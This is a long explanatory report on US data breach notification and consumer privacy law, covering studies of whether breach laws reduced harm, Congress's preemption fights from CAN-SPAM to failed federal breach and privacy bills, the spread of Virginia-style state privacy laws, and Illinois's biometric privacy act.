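If the laws improved security, breaches should have fallen. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed laws, and that misuse of the data did not fall later. They describe these as precisely estimated null results. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* uses a similar design but reports a significant fall in breaches. It also reports that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

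Counting breaches is a poor way to test a law that requires companies to reveal them. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and the public hears about 30. After the law passes, breaches fall to 80 and the public hears about 60. Security has improved, but the recorded number has doubled. Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts for this reason. Greenwood and Vaaler's finding of no effect could hide an improvement, unless disclosure changed in the same way in their comparison states.

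Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured security in a way that does not depend on companies disclosing breaches. When someone visits a website, its server usually sends back the name and version of its software. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved these details, which showed how promptly 213,810 companies installed updates. Companies that ran older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed its law, companies with headquarters there ran server software 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. For the most popular websites, the difference was about a month.

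That change is small, though spillover may again have reduced it, because companies in other states with Californian customers also had a reason to update.

Companies responded more clearly when a law gave them a way to avoid sending notices. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker, who found more encryption in states whose laws exempted encrypted data, though encryption does not keep intruders out of a system.

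Customers and investors do not seem to have punished companies much for breaches. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect was short-lived. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined sales after the retailer Home Depot lost 56 million card numbers in 2014, using one large bank's debit card transactions at 302 stores over 20 weeks. Customers could switch easily at the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, but sales there did not fall relative to the other 114 stores.

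Hydari and colleagues conclude that the laws may be ineffective, but one breach is weak evidence for that. Their sales estimate has a standard error of about 9%, so they could have missed a drop of 10% or more. Their count of store visits is more precise, and visits probably did not fall by more than about 5%.

Security officers gave a more favourable account. In 2007 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley published interviews with seven of them, and Schneier (2007) quotes the clinic's summary in *Security-Breach Notification Laws*. The officers said the duty to notify had given them the authority to introduce new access controls, audits and encryption. Some sent their staff news of breaches at other companies as lessons. The interviews are direct evidence of how the laws could work, but they don't show how common the effect was, because there were only seven officers and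 their departments had gained influence from the laws.

In *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, Thaw (2014) combined interviews with breach records from 2000 to 2010. He found that the combination of state notification laws and federal rules requiring companies to plan their own security prevented more breaches than either did alone. His interviews also suggested that the state laws had the drawback of making companies rely less on their technical staff, whereas the federal rules made them rely more on those staff.

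### What notification cost

Independent figures for the cost of notification are scarce, and the best-known company figures include the other costs of a breach. According to Romanosky and colleagues, ChoicePoint incurred $26 million in fines and fees. Most of that was probably its $15 million settlement with the FTC, which rested on older federal law. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record, and its quarterly profits were up 47% a year later.

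The letters were probably a small part of such totals. California's 2002 law allowed cheaper forms of notice when notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, limits that match at 50 cents a letter. At that price, ChoicePoint's letters to 163,000 people would have cost about $82,000. Call centres, credit monitoring and lawyers can cost far more, and the legal work grows with the number of states whose rules a company must check. Penalties can be larger still. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle a multistate investigation of a data breach.

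Romanosky and colleagues valued the benefit at about $87 million a year, with a range from $25 million to $150 million. They multiplied 5.7% of the average number of complaints, or about 13,600 thefts, by the $6,383 that thieves took in an average case. Victims lost only $422 on average, and businesses bore most of the rest. The estimate would be higher if it included unreported thefts. There is no comparable total for what companies spent, so the estimate cannot show whether the laws were worth their cost.

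People who received the letters also had to act to protect themselves, and many did nothing. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. In an FTC survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. Very few letters listed the stolen data or gave a customer support contact. Some critics warned that frequent notices would teach people to ignore them. Others thought that if most breaches led to no fraud, people would freeze and unfreeze their credit files needlessly.

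These responses limit how much a notification letter can achieve. Kesari proposes that companies automatically enrol people in identity theft protection and let them opt out. This would protect people who never open the letter, but it would turn a duty to disclose into a duty to provide a service, which would cost companies more.

### A public record of breaches

The laws' clearest achievement was to bring breaches into public view. Sotto and Simpson (2007) wrote in *A How-To Guide to Information Security Breaches* that breaches were not new, but that people were now hearing about them in record numbers, with more than 500 reported since 2005. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit consumer organisation, began a public list of breaches in February 2005, starting with the one at ChoicePoint. By early 2007 it estimated that breaches had involved more than 100 million sensitive records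 (Law Journal Newsletters, 2007).

Officials could use the notices even if most recipients threw them away. California's attorney general reviewed 131 notices that 103 organisations submitted in 2012 (Ropes & Gray, *California Attorney General Issues 2012 Data Breach Report*, 2013). She recommended extending the law to usernames and passwords, and the legislature soon did so.

Notifying a state official of a breach does not always make the information public. Kesari found six states that posted breach notices online, but Alabama exempts information from public records requests if a company marks it confidential. Public access also matters for the incident reports that state AI laws require.

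There is no reliable count of breaches from before notification laws, because the public record began only when companies had to disclose them. Researchers have instead relied on identity theft complaints, software versions and share prices. This evidence makes a small reduction in harm plausible, perhaps a few percent of reported identity theft, but studies still disagree about whether any reduction occurred.

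## 2003 to 2026: when Congress overrode state data laws and when it did not

California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003, and a state law against spam was due to follow on 1 January 2004. Congress overrode most of the spam law about two weeks before that date. It had also just passed a statute limiting what states could do about credit reporting and identity theft. For more than a decade afterward, Congress considered bills to replace the state breach notification laws but passed none.

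### CAN-SPAM and California's opt-in rule

California's first marketing email law, from 1998, required senders to label their advertisements and let recipients opt out. By 2003 the legislature had found that spam made up roughly 40% of American email, according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*, and it replaced the opt-out rule with an opt-in rule. A company would need a recipient's direct consent, or an existing business relationship, before sending marketing email to or from a Californian address.

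An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so marketers could not easily treat Californians separately. In *Can-Spam Highlights New Laws for 2004*, the marketing lawyer Andrew Lustigman wrote that California's law threatened to nearly end unsolicited commercial email nationwide. He called the federal act the "California Anti-Spam Disaster Relief Act". *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) describes how marketers lobbied Congress hard to pass a federal law before California's took effect.

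President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. It displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception (Holland & Knight, 2003). State laws not specific to email, such as those on trespass, contract and fraud, also survive (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

Marketers got a single national rule that let them email anyone who had not opted out. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* names preemption as the reason the act had so much industry support. Consumers in every state got a right to opt out, and the act made it a crime to hack into computers to send bulk spam or to falsify its origin. Internet providers could sue spammers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003) notes. Californians lost their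 state's stronger opt-in rule, and people in Delaware lost a similar one.

Courts disagreed about how much state law the exception for deception preserved. In April 2009, a federal court in northern California ruled that the state's law on deceptive commercial email survived (Orrick, 2009). By the end of May, a Los Angeles judge had ruled that CAN-SPAM preempted a California law against false and misleading email (Bronstad, 2009).

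### The credit reporting act of 2003

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the FTC later used against ChoicePoint, generally lets states add their own rules. In 1996 Congress made exceptions in seven areas, including how long a credit reporting agency may take to resolve a disputed entry and how companies under common ownership share customer data. These exceptions were due to expire at the end of 2003. States could then have passed laws in those areas, as long as each law gave consumers greater protection and stated that it supplemented the federal act, according to *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Welborn, 2003).

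The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act made the exceptions permanent, which protected lenders and credit agencies from a new patchwork of state laws. In *After the FACT Act*, a guide for Consumers Union, Hillebrand (2013) called this change the biggest loss for consumers.

Consumers gained a free credit report every year, which only seven states had previously guaranteed. The act also provided for fraud alerts on credit files and for blocking entries that resulted from identity theft. It limited how much of a card number a shop could print on a receipt. Welborn lists state laws on all these subjects among those the act displaced.

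How far the federal law displaced state laws depends on which of two preemption clauses applies. One clause preempts state law on the whole "subject matter regulated under" a federal provision. For example, a business that dealt with an identity thief must give the victim copies of the records within 30 days, and Hillebrand thought a state probably could not shorten that period. Most of the new identity theft provisions come under a narrower clause, which preempts state law only on the conduct that the federal provision requires. The federal duty to provide free reports does not apply to regional credit agencies, so on Hillebrand's reading a state could still require those agencies to provide them.

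The House approved the final text by 379 votes to 49, and the Senate agreed without opposition. The House opponents were a few Californians who objected to preempting their state's law and some Republicans who favoured states' rights, according to a credit union lobbyist cited in CU Times' *Congress Sends FCRA to the President* (2003). The House had earlier rejected an amendment by Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, to spare her state's new financial privacy law, according to Chief Marketer's *House Renews Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

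The two statutes had the same deadline, 1 January 2004. If Congress had done nothing by then, marketers would have had to obey California's opt-in rule and lenders would have lost their protection from stricter state laws. Businesses therefore had a strong reason to accept new national duties in return for preemption. Most members of Congress could also offer their constituents a free annual credit report, which 43 states did not guarantee.

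### The general breach bills

After ChoicePoint, businesses asked for a single national standard on breaches too, but this time Congress faced no deadline. Committees approved six general data security bills in 2005 and 2006, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security* (2008).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved one of them, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, by 41 votes to 0 in March 2006. The Financial Services Committee's rival bill exempted companies already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy and security law for financial institutions. The Energy and Commerce bill would have put credit unions, among others, under the FTC. *Data Security Legislation Caught Up in Politics* (CU Times, 2006) reported that neither committee would give way. Barney Frank, who chaired Financial Services from 2007, tried to get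 the legislators involved to agree on common principles, but a lobbyist told CU Times that this had failed (*Data Security Legislation Caught in Jurisdictional Logjam*, 2007).

Bobby Rush, an Illinois Democrat, reintroduced the bill in 2009 as H.R. 2221, with Republican co-sponsors. The House passed it by voice vote on 8 December, but the Senate never voted on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had urged Congress to let stronger state laws stand, according to its *House Passes Data Breach Bill* (2009). In 2011 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved three breach bills, all along party lines, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes Breach Notices Bills*.

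In January 2015, President Barack Obama proposed a national law that would have required notice within 30 days and replaced state notification laws. Health Data Management's *Where Congress Stands on National Breach Notification Law* described his draft as unlikely to advance but likely to influence any Senate bill. That April, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a different bill, H.R. 1770, 29 to 20. The table compares H.R. 1770 with the 2009 bill, using the committee's *Data Accountability and Trust Act* (2009) and *Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2017).

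| Term | H.R. 2221 (2009) | H.R. 1770 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| State law displaced | Provisions that expressly require data security practices or breach notices | Any law "relating to or with respect to" data security or breach notices |
| State law kept | Trespass, contract, tort and fraud law | Common law |
| When a company need not notify | No reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct | No reasonable risk of identity theft, economic harm or financial fraud |
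| Deadline | 60 days after discovery | 30 days after the company restores its system and assesses the breach |
| Help for victims | Two years of free credit reports or monitoring | None |
| Most that a state can recover for late or missing notices | $5 million per breach | $2.5 million per breach |
| Furthest stage | Passed the House | Approved in committee |

The committee's Democrats agreed that the country needed a federal law but said H.R. 1770 would leave consumers worse off. They counted 38 state laws that required notice in more circumstances than the bill did. Some of those laws also covered medical histories and health insurance details, which the bill left out. The bill would have let state attorneys general enforce it but would not have required companies to tell them about breaches. The Democrats also read the $2.5 million limit as a total for all states, so if one attorney general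 recovered the full amount, the others would get nothing.

The attorneys general also objected, warning Congress in a 2015 letter that preempting stronger state laws would leave consumers less protected, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Calls on Congress to Preserve States Authority*. In 2005, 44 attorneys general had asked for a national law that left state law and enforcement in place. Consumer groups opposed a rival 2015 bill, H.R. 2205, for the same reason and told its sponsors' committee that it would do "far more harm than good", according to PIRG's *House Committee Launches Trojan Horse Assault On State Privacy Laws*.

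Some Democrats would have accepted preemption in return for stricter rules. Rush and Jan Schakowsky offered a substitute that preempted state laws but dropped the financial harm test and required notice to attorneys general. It won some Republican votes but failed. Anna Eshoo of California proposed making her state's standards a federal floor, which also failed.

The technology trade group CompTIA wanted preemption but was still seeking changes before it could back the bill, according to its *Data Breach Bill Advances to House Floor*. The committee's chairman, Fred Upton, said at the start of the meeting that the bill needed more work, according to NACS's *Legislative Wrangling Over Data Security and Breach Notification Act* (2015). The committee filed its report on 3 January 2017, the last day of that Congress, and the House never voted on the bill.

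In 2018 the same two House committees were again working separately. Blaine Luetkemeyer had a draft in Financial Services while Bob Latta held listening sessions for Energy and Commerce, according to *It may be 'wait 'til next year'* (Mitchell, 2018). That effort produced no general law either, and from 2019 Congress turned its attention towards broader privacy bills.

### Federal rules for particular sectors

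Congress did act where a breach fell within one agency's responsibilities. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop holding data on 26.5 million veterans and military personnel, and by the end of the year Congress had required the Department of Veterans Affairs to notify veterans of breaches. Later rules covered particular industries.

| Sector | Main federal duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Tell patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and also notify the Department of Health and Human Services | Applied from 2009 |
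| Banks | Tell customers if misuse of their data is reasonably possible; tell the bank's regulator of serious incidents within 36 hours | Customer guidance from 2005, regulator rule from 2022 |
| Public companies | Tell investors about an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | Applied from December 2023 |
| Critical infrastructure, such as power and water | Report major incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 | Statute of 2022; binding only after a final rule, which the agency proposed in 2024 but did not finish by its October 2025 deadline |

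Only the federal health and bank customer rules require a company to tell the people whose data it lost. The other federal rules require notice to officials or investors, so they could not replace the state laws. The health and bank rules also leave states considerable room to require more. Many state laws accept compliance with these two sets of rules, so a hospital or bank had less to gain from a general federal law than a retailer did. It could also lose if the new law put it under a second regulator.

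### Why the general bills failed

Businesses had already adapted to the state laws, which may be why they did not push harder for preemption. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2009 that much of the industry already met many of H.R. 2221's requirements. By 2015 it described notifying people after a breach as standard practice at most businesses, and expected H.R. 1770's notice rules to add little cost. Preemption would therefore have spared these businesses fairly little, mainly legal work and exposure to the strictest states' laws. But adaptation cannot explain why preemption failed in 2006, when only about half the states had laws at the start of the year and companies still had much to gain from stopping more states from passing them. Trade groups were still asking for preemption in 2015, so businesses had not lost interest.

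Consumer advocates had good reason to prefer no federal law to a weak one that preempted state laws, because the state laws would otherwise stay in force and keep improving. The Congressional Research Service reported that businesses opposed a federal minimum that states could exceed, because the strictest state's law would then become the standard in practice. This conflict explains much of the opposition to H.R. 1770 but less of what happened earlier, since Democrats had joined the 41–0 committee vote in 2006 and sponsored the bill the House passed in 2009, and both bills preempted state law.

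The clearest evidence from 2005 to 2007 concerns committees, eight of which had authority over some part of the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). In Government Executive's *A year after major breach, data-security bills stalled* (2007), Larry Clinton, who led an industry group called the Internet Security Alliance, blamed the 2006 failure on "the jurisdictional lines -- not a lack of consensus on ideas". That goes too far, because the Congressional Research Service also blamed disagreements about preemption, credit freezes, enforcement and the risk that should trigger notice. The committees were partly fighting on behalf of the industries they oversaw, as the proposed exemption for financial companies shows. Committee rivalry also cannot explain why the three Senate bills of 2011 split a single committee by party.

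Committee disputes were therefore probably the main obstacle at first, and disagreement over the strength of the federal standard became more important later. Congress could more easily leave both unresolved because companies had adapted to the state laws. In 2003, marketers and lenders had faced a date after which congressional inaction would cost them a great deal. Each new breach notification law, by contrast, added only a little to the costs of a company that was already notifying Californians.

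## 2018 to 2026: state privacy laws and the practices they made national

Breach notification laws apply once a company has lost control of personal data. They do not limit what it collects or sells. In 2018, California set general rules on collection and sale with the California Consumer Privacy Act, the first comprehensive privacy law. These state laws give consumers general rights over personal data across most industries. By November 2026, 23 states had enacted one, and nearly all except California had based theirs on a different text, which technology companies had helped to write.

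### The ballot initiative behind California's law

Californians can put a proposed statute to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, gathered enough to put a privacy initiative on the November ballot. The initiative would have let people sue companies that violated it. California's legislature cannot amend a voter-approved statute unless the statute allows it, so companies risked a strict law that they could not easily lobby to change.

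Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June, the last day for withdrawal. Legislators passed one unanimously that day, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it. The bill kept much of the initiative but let people sue only over data breaches. The deadline had much the same effect as the one Congress faced in 2003 over spam and credit reporting, because many businesses disliked the bill but expected worse without it. Amazon's policy staff wrote that year, "We strongly prefer no regulation", and planned to seek narrowing amendments if they could not avoid it, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021).

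From January 2020, Californians could see the data a company held about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. The rushed act gave no special protection to sensitive data, required no risk assessments and did not let people correct errors in their data (Francis, 2025, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*).

Mactaggart proposed a second initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in November 2020. It filled those gaps and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules and shares enforcement with the attorney general. It also ended companies' guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The legislature can amend the act by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, so companies are unlikely to persuade legislators to weaken it.

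### Virginia's rival template

Virginia became the second state with a comprehensive privacy law in March 2021. The law's text derives from the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that borrowed many terms from European data protection law. Legislators in Washington State first introduced the bill in 2019 but never passed it, largely because they disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue.

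The Virginia law lets people see, correct and delete their data and get a copy of it. They can also opt out of the sale of their data, targeted advertising, and profiling used for important decisions such as lending. A company needs consent before it uses sensitive data, such as health information or a precise location. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

David Marsden, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the bill, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted it. A lobbyist working for Amazon gave him the text. Amazon's political donations in Virginia grew from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. The company said it supported the law because it gave businesses certainty while protecting consumer data. Amazon also referred Marsden to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank it helps fund, for technical advice. The forum said it operates independently and has more than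 200 donors.

Industry lobbyists then carried the template to other states. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026), in *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the campaign group Issue One, followed the process through lobbying records and hearings:

- In Connecticut, a bill with a private right of action failed in 2020, and a revised version failed in 2021. The state passed a law close to Virginia's in 2022, after its sponsor negotiated the text with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.
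- In Utah, Senator Kirk Cullimore told The Markup that a lawyer with corporate clients had sent him suggested language. "I introduced the bill as that," he said, in an article republished by The Next Web (2022).
- In Montana, Senator Daniel Zolnikov wanted to follow Connecticut's law, which was by then stronger than Virginia's. Kingman privately urged him to drop it, then promoted the same Connecticut model in Maryland three months later. Zolnikov resisted the most aggressive changes.
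- In Maine, Kingman argued against a stricter bill in 2023 by telling legislators that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly a quarter of Americans. Maine passed neither that bill nor its Virginia-style rival.

These cases show that companies supplied the language and defended it. They are weaker evidence that the states would otherwise have passed stronger laws, since Washington, Alaska and Maine ended up with no comprehensive law. Another reason few states copied California, Francis suggests, is that its law kept changing through initiatives, amendments and regulations, so there was no stable text to borrow. California's short breach notification law had been easier to copy.

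The Virginia template also appealed to both parties. A Democratic governor signed Virginia's law, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *A red wave of state privacy wars* (2023) noted that all the comprehensive privacy laws passed so far that year came from states under full Republican control.

Some states changed the template when they copied it. Virginia counts an exchange of data as a sale only if it is for money, but Colorado and Connecticut widened the definition to include exchanges for other things of value. If a shop gives an advertising company its customer data in return for free analytics, that can be a sale in Colorado but not in Virginia.

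### Twenty-three laws

*CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, counted 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws in November 2026. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24, apparently because it includes Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

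No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026, and their largely Virginia-style laws take effect in 2027 or 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Privacy laws have spread more slowly than breach notification laws, which 46 states had enacted within eight years of California's. They also require more of companies, and no single scandal spurred states to pass them, as the ChoicePoint breach did for breach notification laws.

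By Francis's count, states using versions of the Virginia framework had about 108 million residents even before the 2026 laws, compared with 39 million in California. Privacy advocates consider most of these laws weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded 19 of them and gave eight an F and none an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026).

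### California, Virginia and Maryland compared

Maryland passed a law in 2024 that follows much of Virginia's structure but sets stricter limits on what companies may collect. The table compares the California, Virginia and Maryland laws. Virginia's thresholds come from the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-576. Scope; exemptions*. Most of the enforcement terms come from *The State of Privacy*, a June 2026 survey of 21 state laws by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The remaining terms come from the California and Maryland statutes.

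| Term | California | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered (any one test is enough) | Revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation; data on 100,000 consumers or households; or half of revenue from selling or sharing data | Data on 100,000 consumers; or on 25,000, with over half of revenue from selling data | Data on 35,000 consumers; or on 10,000, with over 20% of revenue from selling data |
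| Ordinary data | Opt-out of sale and sharing | Opt-out of sale, targeted advertising and some profiling | Same as Virginia |
| Sensitive data | Opt-out: consumers can limit its use | Opt-in: the company needs consent | Only if strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested; no sale |
| Data minimisation (limit on collection) | "Reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose | "Adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for disclosed purposes | "Reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a product the consumer requested |
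| Right to cure (fix a violation before a penalty) | At officials' discretion | Guaranteed, 30 days | At the attorney general's discretion, 60 days |
| Enforcement | Privacy agency and attorney general; individuals can sue over some data breaches | Attorney general only | Attorney general; no private right of action under the act |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional or involving children, before inflation adjustments | $7,500 | $10,000, then $25,000 for repeat violations |

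A shop that has $10 million in revenue, sells no data, and has 40,000 customers in each of the three states would have to comply only in Maryland.

The limits on collection differ more than their wording suggests. Suppose the maker of a torch app wants to record users' precise location and sell it to advertisers. Under the Virginia terms in the table, the company could do so by disclosing the purpose and getting consent. Maryland would forbid it even with consent, because the app does not need location data to work as a torch. In California the result would depend partly on what users reasonably expect. ITIF groups California with Maryland because both statutes use the phrase "reasonably necessary and proportionate", but California judges necessity by the company's purpose and Maryland by what the customer asked for.

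Virginia has since tightened its rules. It restricted the use of reproductive health data starting in July 2025, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, and in 2026 it moved to ban the sale of precise location data, as Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports. That ban would probably prohibit the torch app's plan.

### How far the laws agree

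ITIF found more agreement than disagreement among the 21 laws. Nineteen define personal data in the same words, as information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. All 21 let people see, delete and obtain a copy of their data, and 18 require consent to use sensitive data. Only California gives individuals any right to sue. The laws differ mainly on the right to cure, which 10 states guarantee and 11 leave to officials' discretion, and on universal opt-out mechanisms, which 12 states recognise. These let a person tell all websites at once not to sell their data, usually through a browser setting.

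The survey's finding that the state laws broadly agree fits poorly with its opening claim that the patchwork is "unworkable in the long term". The finding is more persuasive because it weakens part of ITIF's own case for having Congress preempt all of the state laws. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) also sees more similarities than differences among the laws.

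Companies seem to have coped better than many people expected. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum told Axios in 2024 that most companies could build one compliance operation to handle the differences between states. The law firm Perkins Coie says that adding the two newest laws of spring 2026 to an existing programme "will likely be a light lift", because they differ from other states' laws mostly by leaving out obligations (*Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation*).

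There is also evidence of divergence between states. Lamont warned in the same interview that Maryland's limits on collection could lead to much more of it. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists differences that a company has to track in coverage, sensitive data, profiling, protections for teenagers, risk assessments and contracts. From January 2027, Delaware's amended law will cover companies with data on as few as 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000. It will also require them to investigate the third parties to which they disclose data, which no other state requires.

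Most of these differences add duties without conflicting. Precise location data, for example, usually means data that places a person within 1,750 feet, but California and Colorado use 1,850 feet. A company can apply the larger radius everywhere. A company that investigates a data buyer to comply with Delaware's law does not break any other state's law by doing so. One programme can therefore satisfy every state, as Lamont said, but it becomes more expensive each time a state adds a requirement. Trade groups cite those costs when they ask Congress for preemption.

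Limits on collecting and selling data are harder to fit into a single programme because they can reduce revenue as well as take up staff time. A company that sells sensitive data therefore has a reason to obey limits on those sales only where it must. Connecticut adopted a stricter collection standard in 2026. Despite the advertising industry's opposition, Delaware barred companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for a product the consumer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). California's governor vetoed a broader ban, calling it "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).

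### Which privacy practices became national

Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would give all its American customers the core rights in California's act. It had already extended the main European data rights to customers worldwide in 2018, so the extra cost was probably small.

Amazon had opposed California's law, but in 2020 it began letting all American consumers request their personal data. Ibraheem Samirah, a Virginia legislator who had opposed the Amazon-drafted bill, obtained his file in 2021, more than a year before Virginia's law took effect. The file contained more than 1,000 of his phone contacts and a record of when he had listened to the Quran. One of the Reuters reporters who made the same request learned that Amazon held over 90,000 voice recordings of her family.

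Amazon's 2021 privacy policy, however, promised access and deletion only "to the extent required by applicable law". A customer in a state without a privacy law could get a copy of their data but had little recourse if Amazon refused or later stopped providing copies.

These two companies are very large, so their choices do not show what most businesses did, but they do fit the cost comparison in the first section. Once a company has built a system to find and export a customer's data, offering it to people in other states costs little, and refusing them requires checking where they live. A right to stop data sales is different because each person who uses it may reduce the company's advertising revenue.

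California's act makes it easy for businesses to offer that right only to Californians. A business must normally put an opt-out link on its homepage, but it can leave the link off the page that other Americans see if it directs Californians to a separate homepage. The state has also built a website, open only to California residents, where people can use one request to tell every registered data broker to delete their data.

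Browser opt-out signals fall somewhere between the two. A setting such as Global Privacy Control sends every website a person visits a request not to sell their data. California's regulations treat this signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Because the signal does not show where the user lives, a website can either honour it for everyone or estimate each visitor's state from their internet address and risk mistakes.

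From January 2027, California will require browser makers to include a setting that sends websites an opt-out signal. They will probably offer it nationwide, since they distribute much the same software everywhere. But websites can ignore the signal when it comes from someone in a state that doesn't require them to honor it, so honoring it may not become a national practice.

### Illinois and the right to sue

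An older Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, lets individuals enforce a privacy rule. A company must get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the face or hand. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus legal fees.

The law attracted little litigation until 2015. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. That made large class actions easier to bring. Facebook settled one over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million, which a judge approved in 2021, and Google settled another over Google Photos for $100 million in 2022.

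Some companies withheld products from Illinois instead. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because it recognises faces. Google left Illinois and Texas out of a 2018 feature that matched selfies with portraits in museums, and Meta switched off some camera effects in the same two states in 2022. Disabling a minor feature in one state costs little, so the strict rule did not spread to other states through these products.

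The law sometimes had national effects when the technology was central to the business. Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from photos on the internet, settled an Illinois lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing not to sell access to most private companies nationwide. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system worldwide and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so its own Illinois settlement was probably one reason among several.

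Attorneys general, as well as private plaintiffs, can make a biometric law expensive to break. Texas lets only its attorney general enforce its biometric law, and in 2024 he won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. But Texas did not sue Meta until 2022, seven years after the first Illinois suits against Facebook. In Washington State, industry lobbyists negotiated exemptions to the 2017 biometric law, and Amazon's own policy staff thought it had "little, if any" direct effect on the company's practices.

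The Illinois right to sue also exposed ordinary employers to very large claims. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a company violates the act each time it scans a finger without consent. An employee who scans in and out on 250 working days makes 500 scans, worth up to $500,000 at $1,000 per negligent violation, or $50 million for 100 such employees. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that its own liability could exceed $17 billion. The court said judges could award less and asked the legislature to reconsider the policy.

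Illinois amended the act in August 2024. A person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way, which cuts the maximum in the example from $50 million to $100,000. The amendment also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature, and it keeps the individual right to sue.

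## 2019 to 2026: why Congress has not passed a general privacy law

While states were passing privacy laws, both parties in Congress were drafting national ones. Most of these bills would have let people see, correct and delete their data, with the FTC as the main enforcer. But the parties disagreed about whether a federal law should displace state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke it. Those disagreements helped to stop bills in 2022 and 2024. A third bill, introduced in April 2026, has had a subcommittee hearing and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

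### Preemption in exchange for lawsuits

The parties started from nearly opposite positions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) shows. A bill by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, would have let individuals sue and would have overridden only those state laws that gave less protection than the bill did. A 2021 draft by House Republicans would have overridden state laws without letting individuals sue.

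Businesses wanted a single rule and consumer groups wanted a law that people could enforce themselves, so each side could offer something the other wanted. A federal law that overrides state laws also makes private lawsuits more important as a safeguard against weak federal enforcement, because states can't enforce their own laws or pass stronger ones if the FTC neglects the federal one. Preemption can also take away existing rights to sue, such as the one in Illinois's biometric law.

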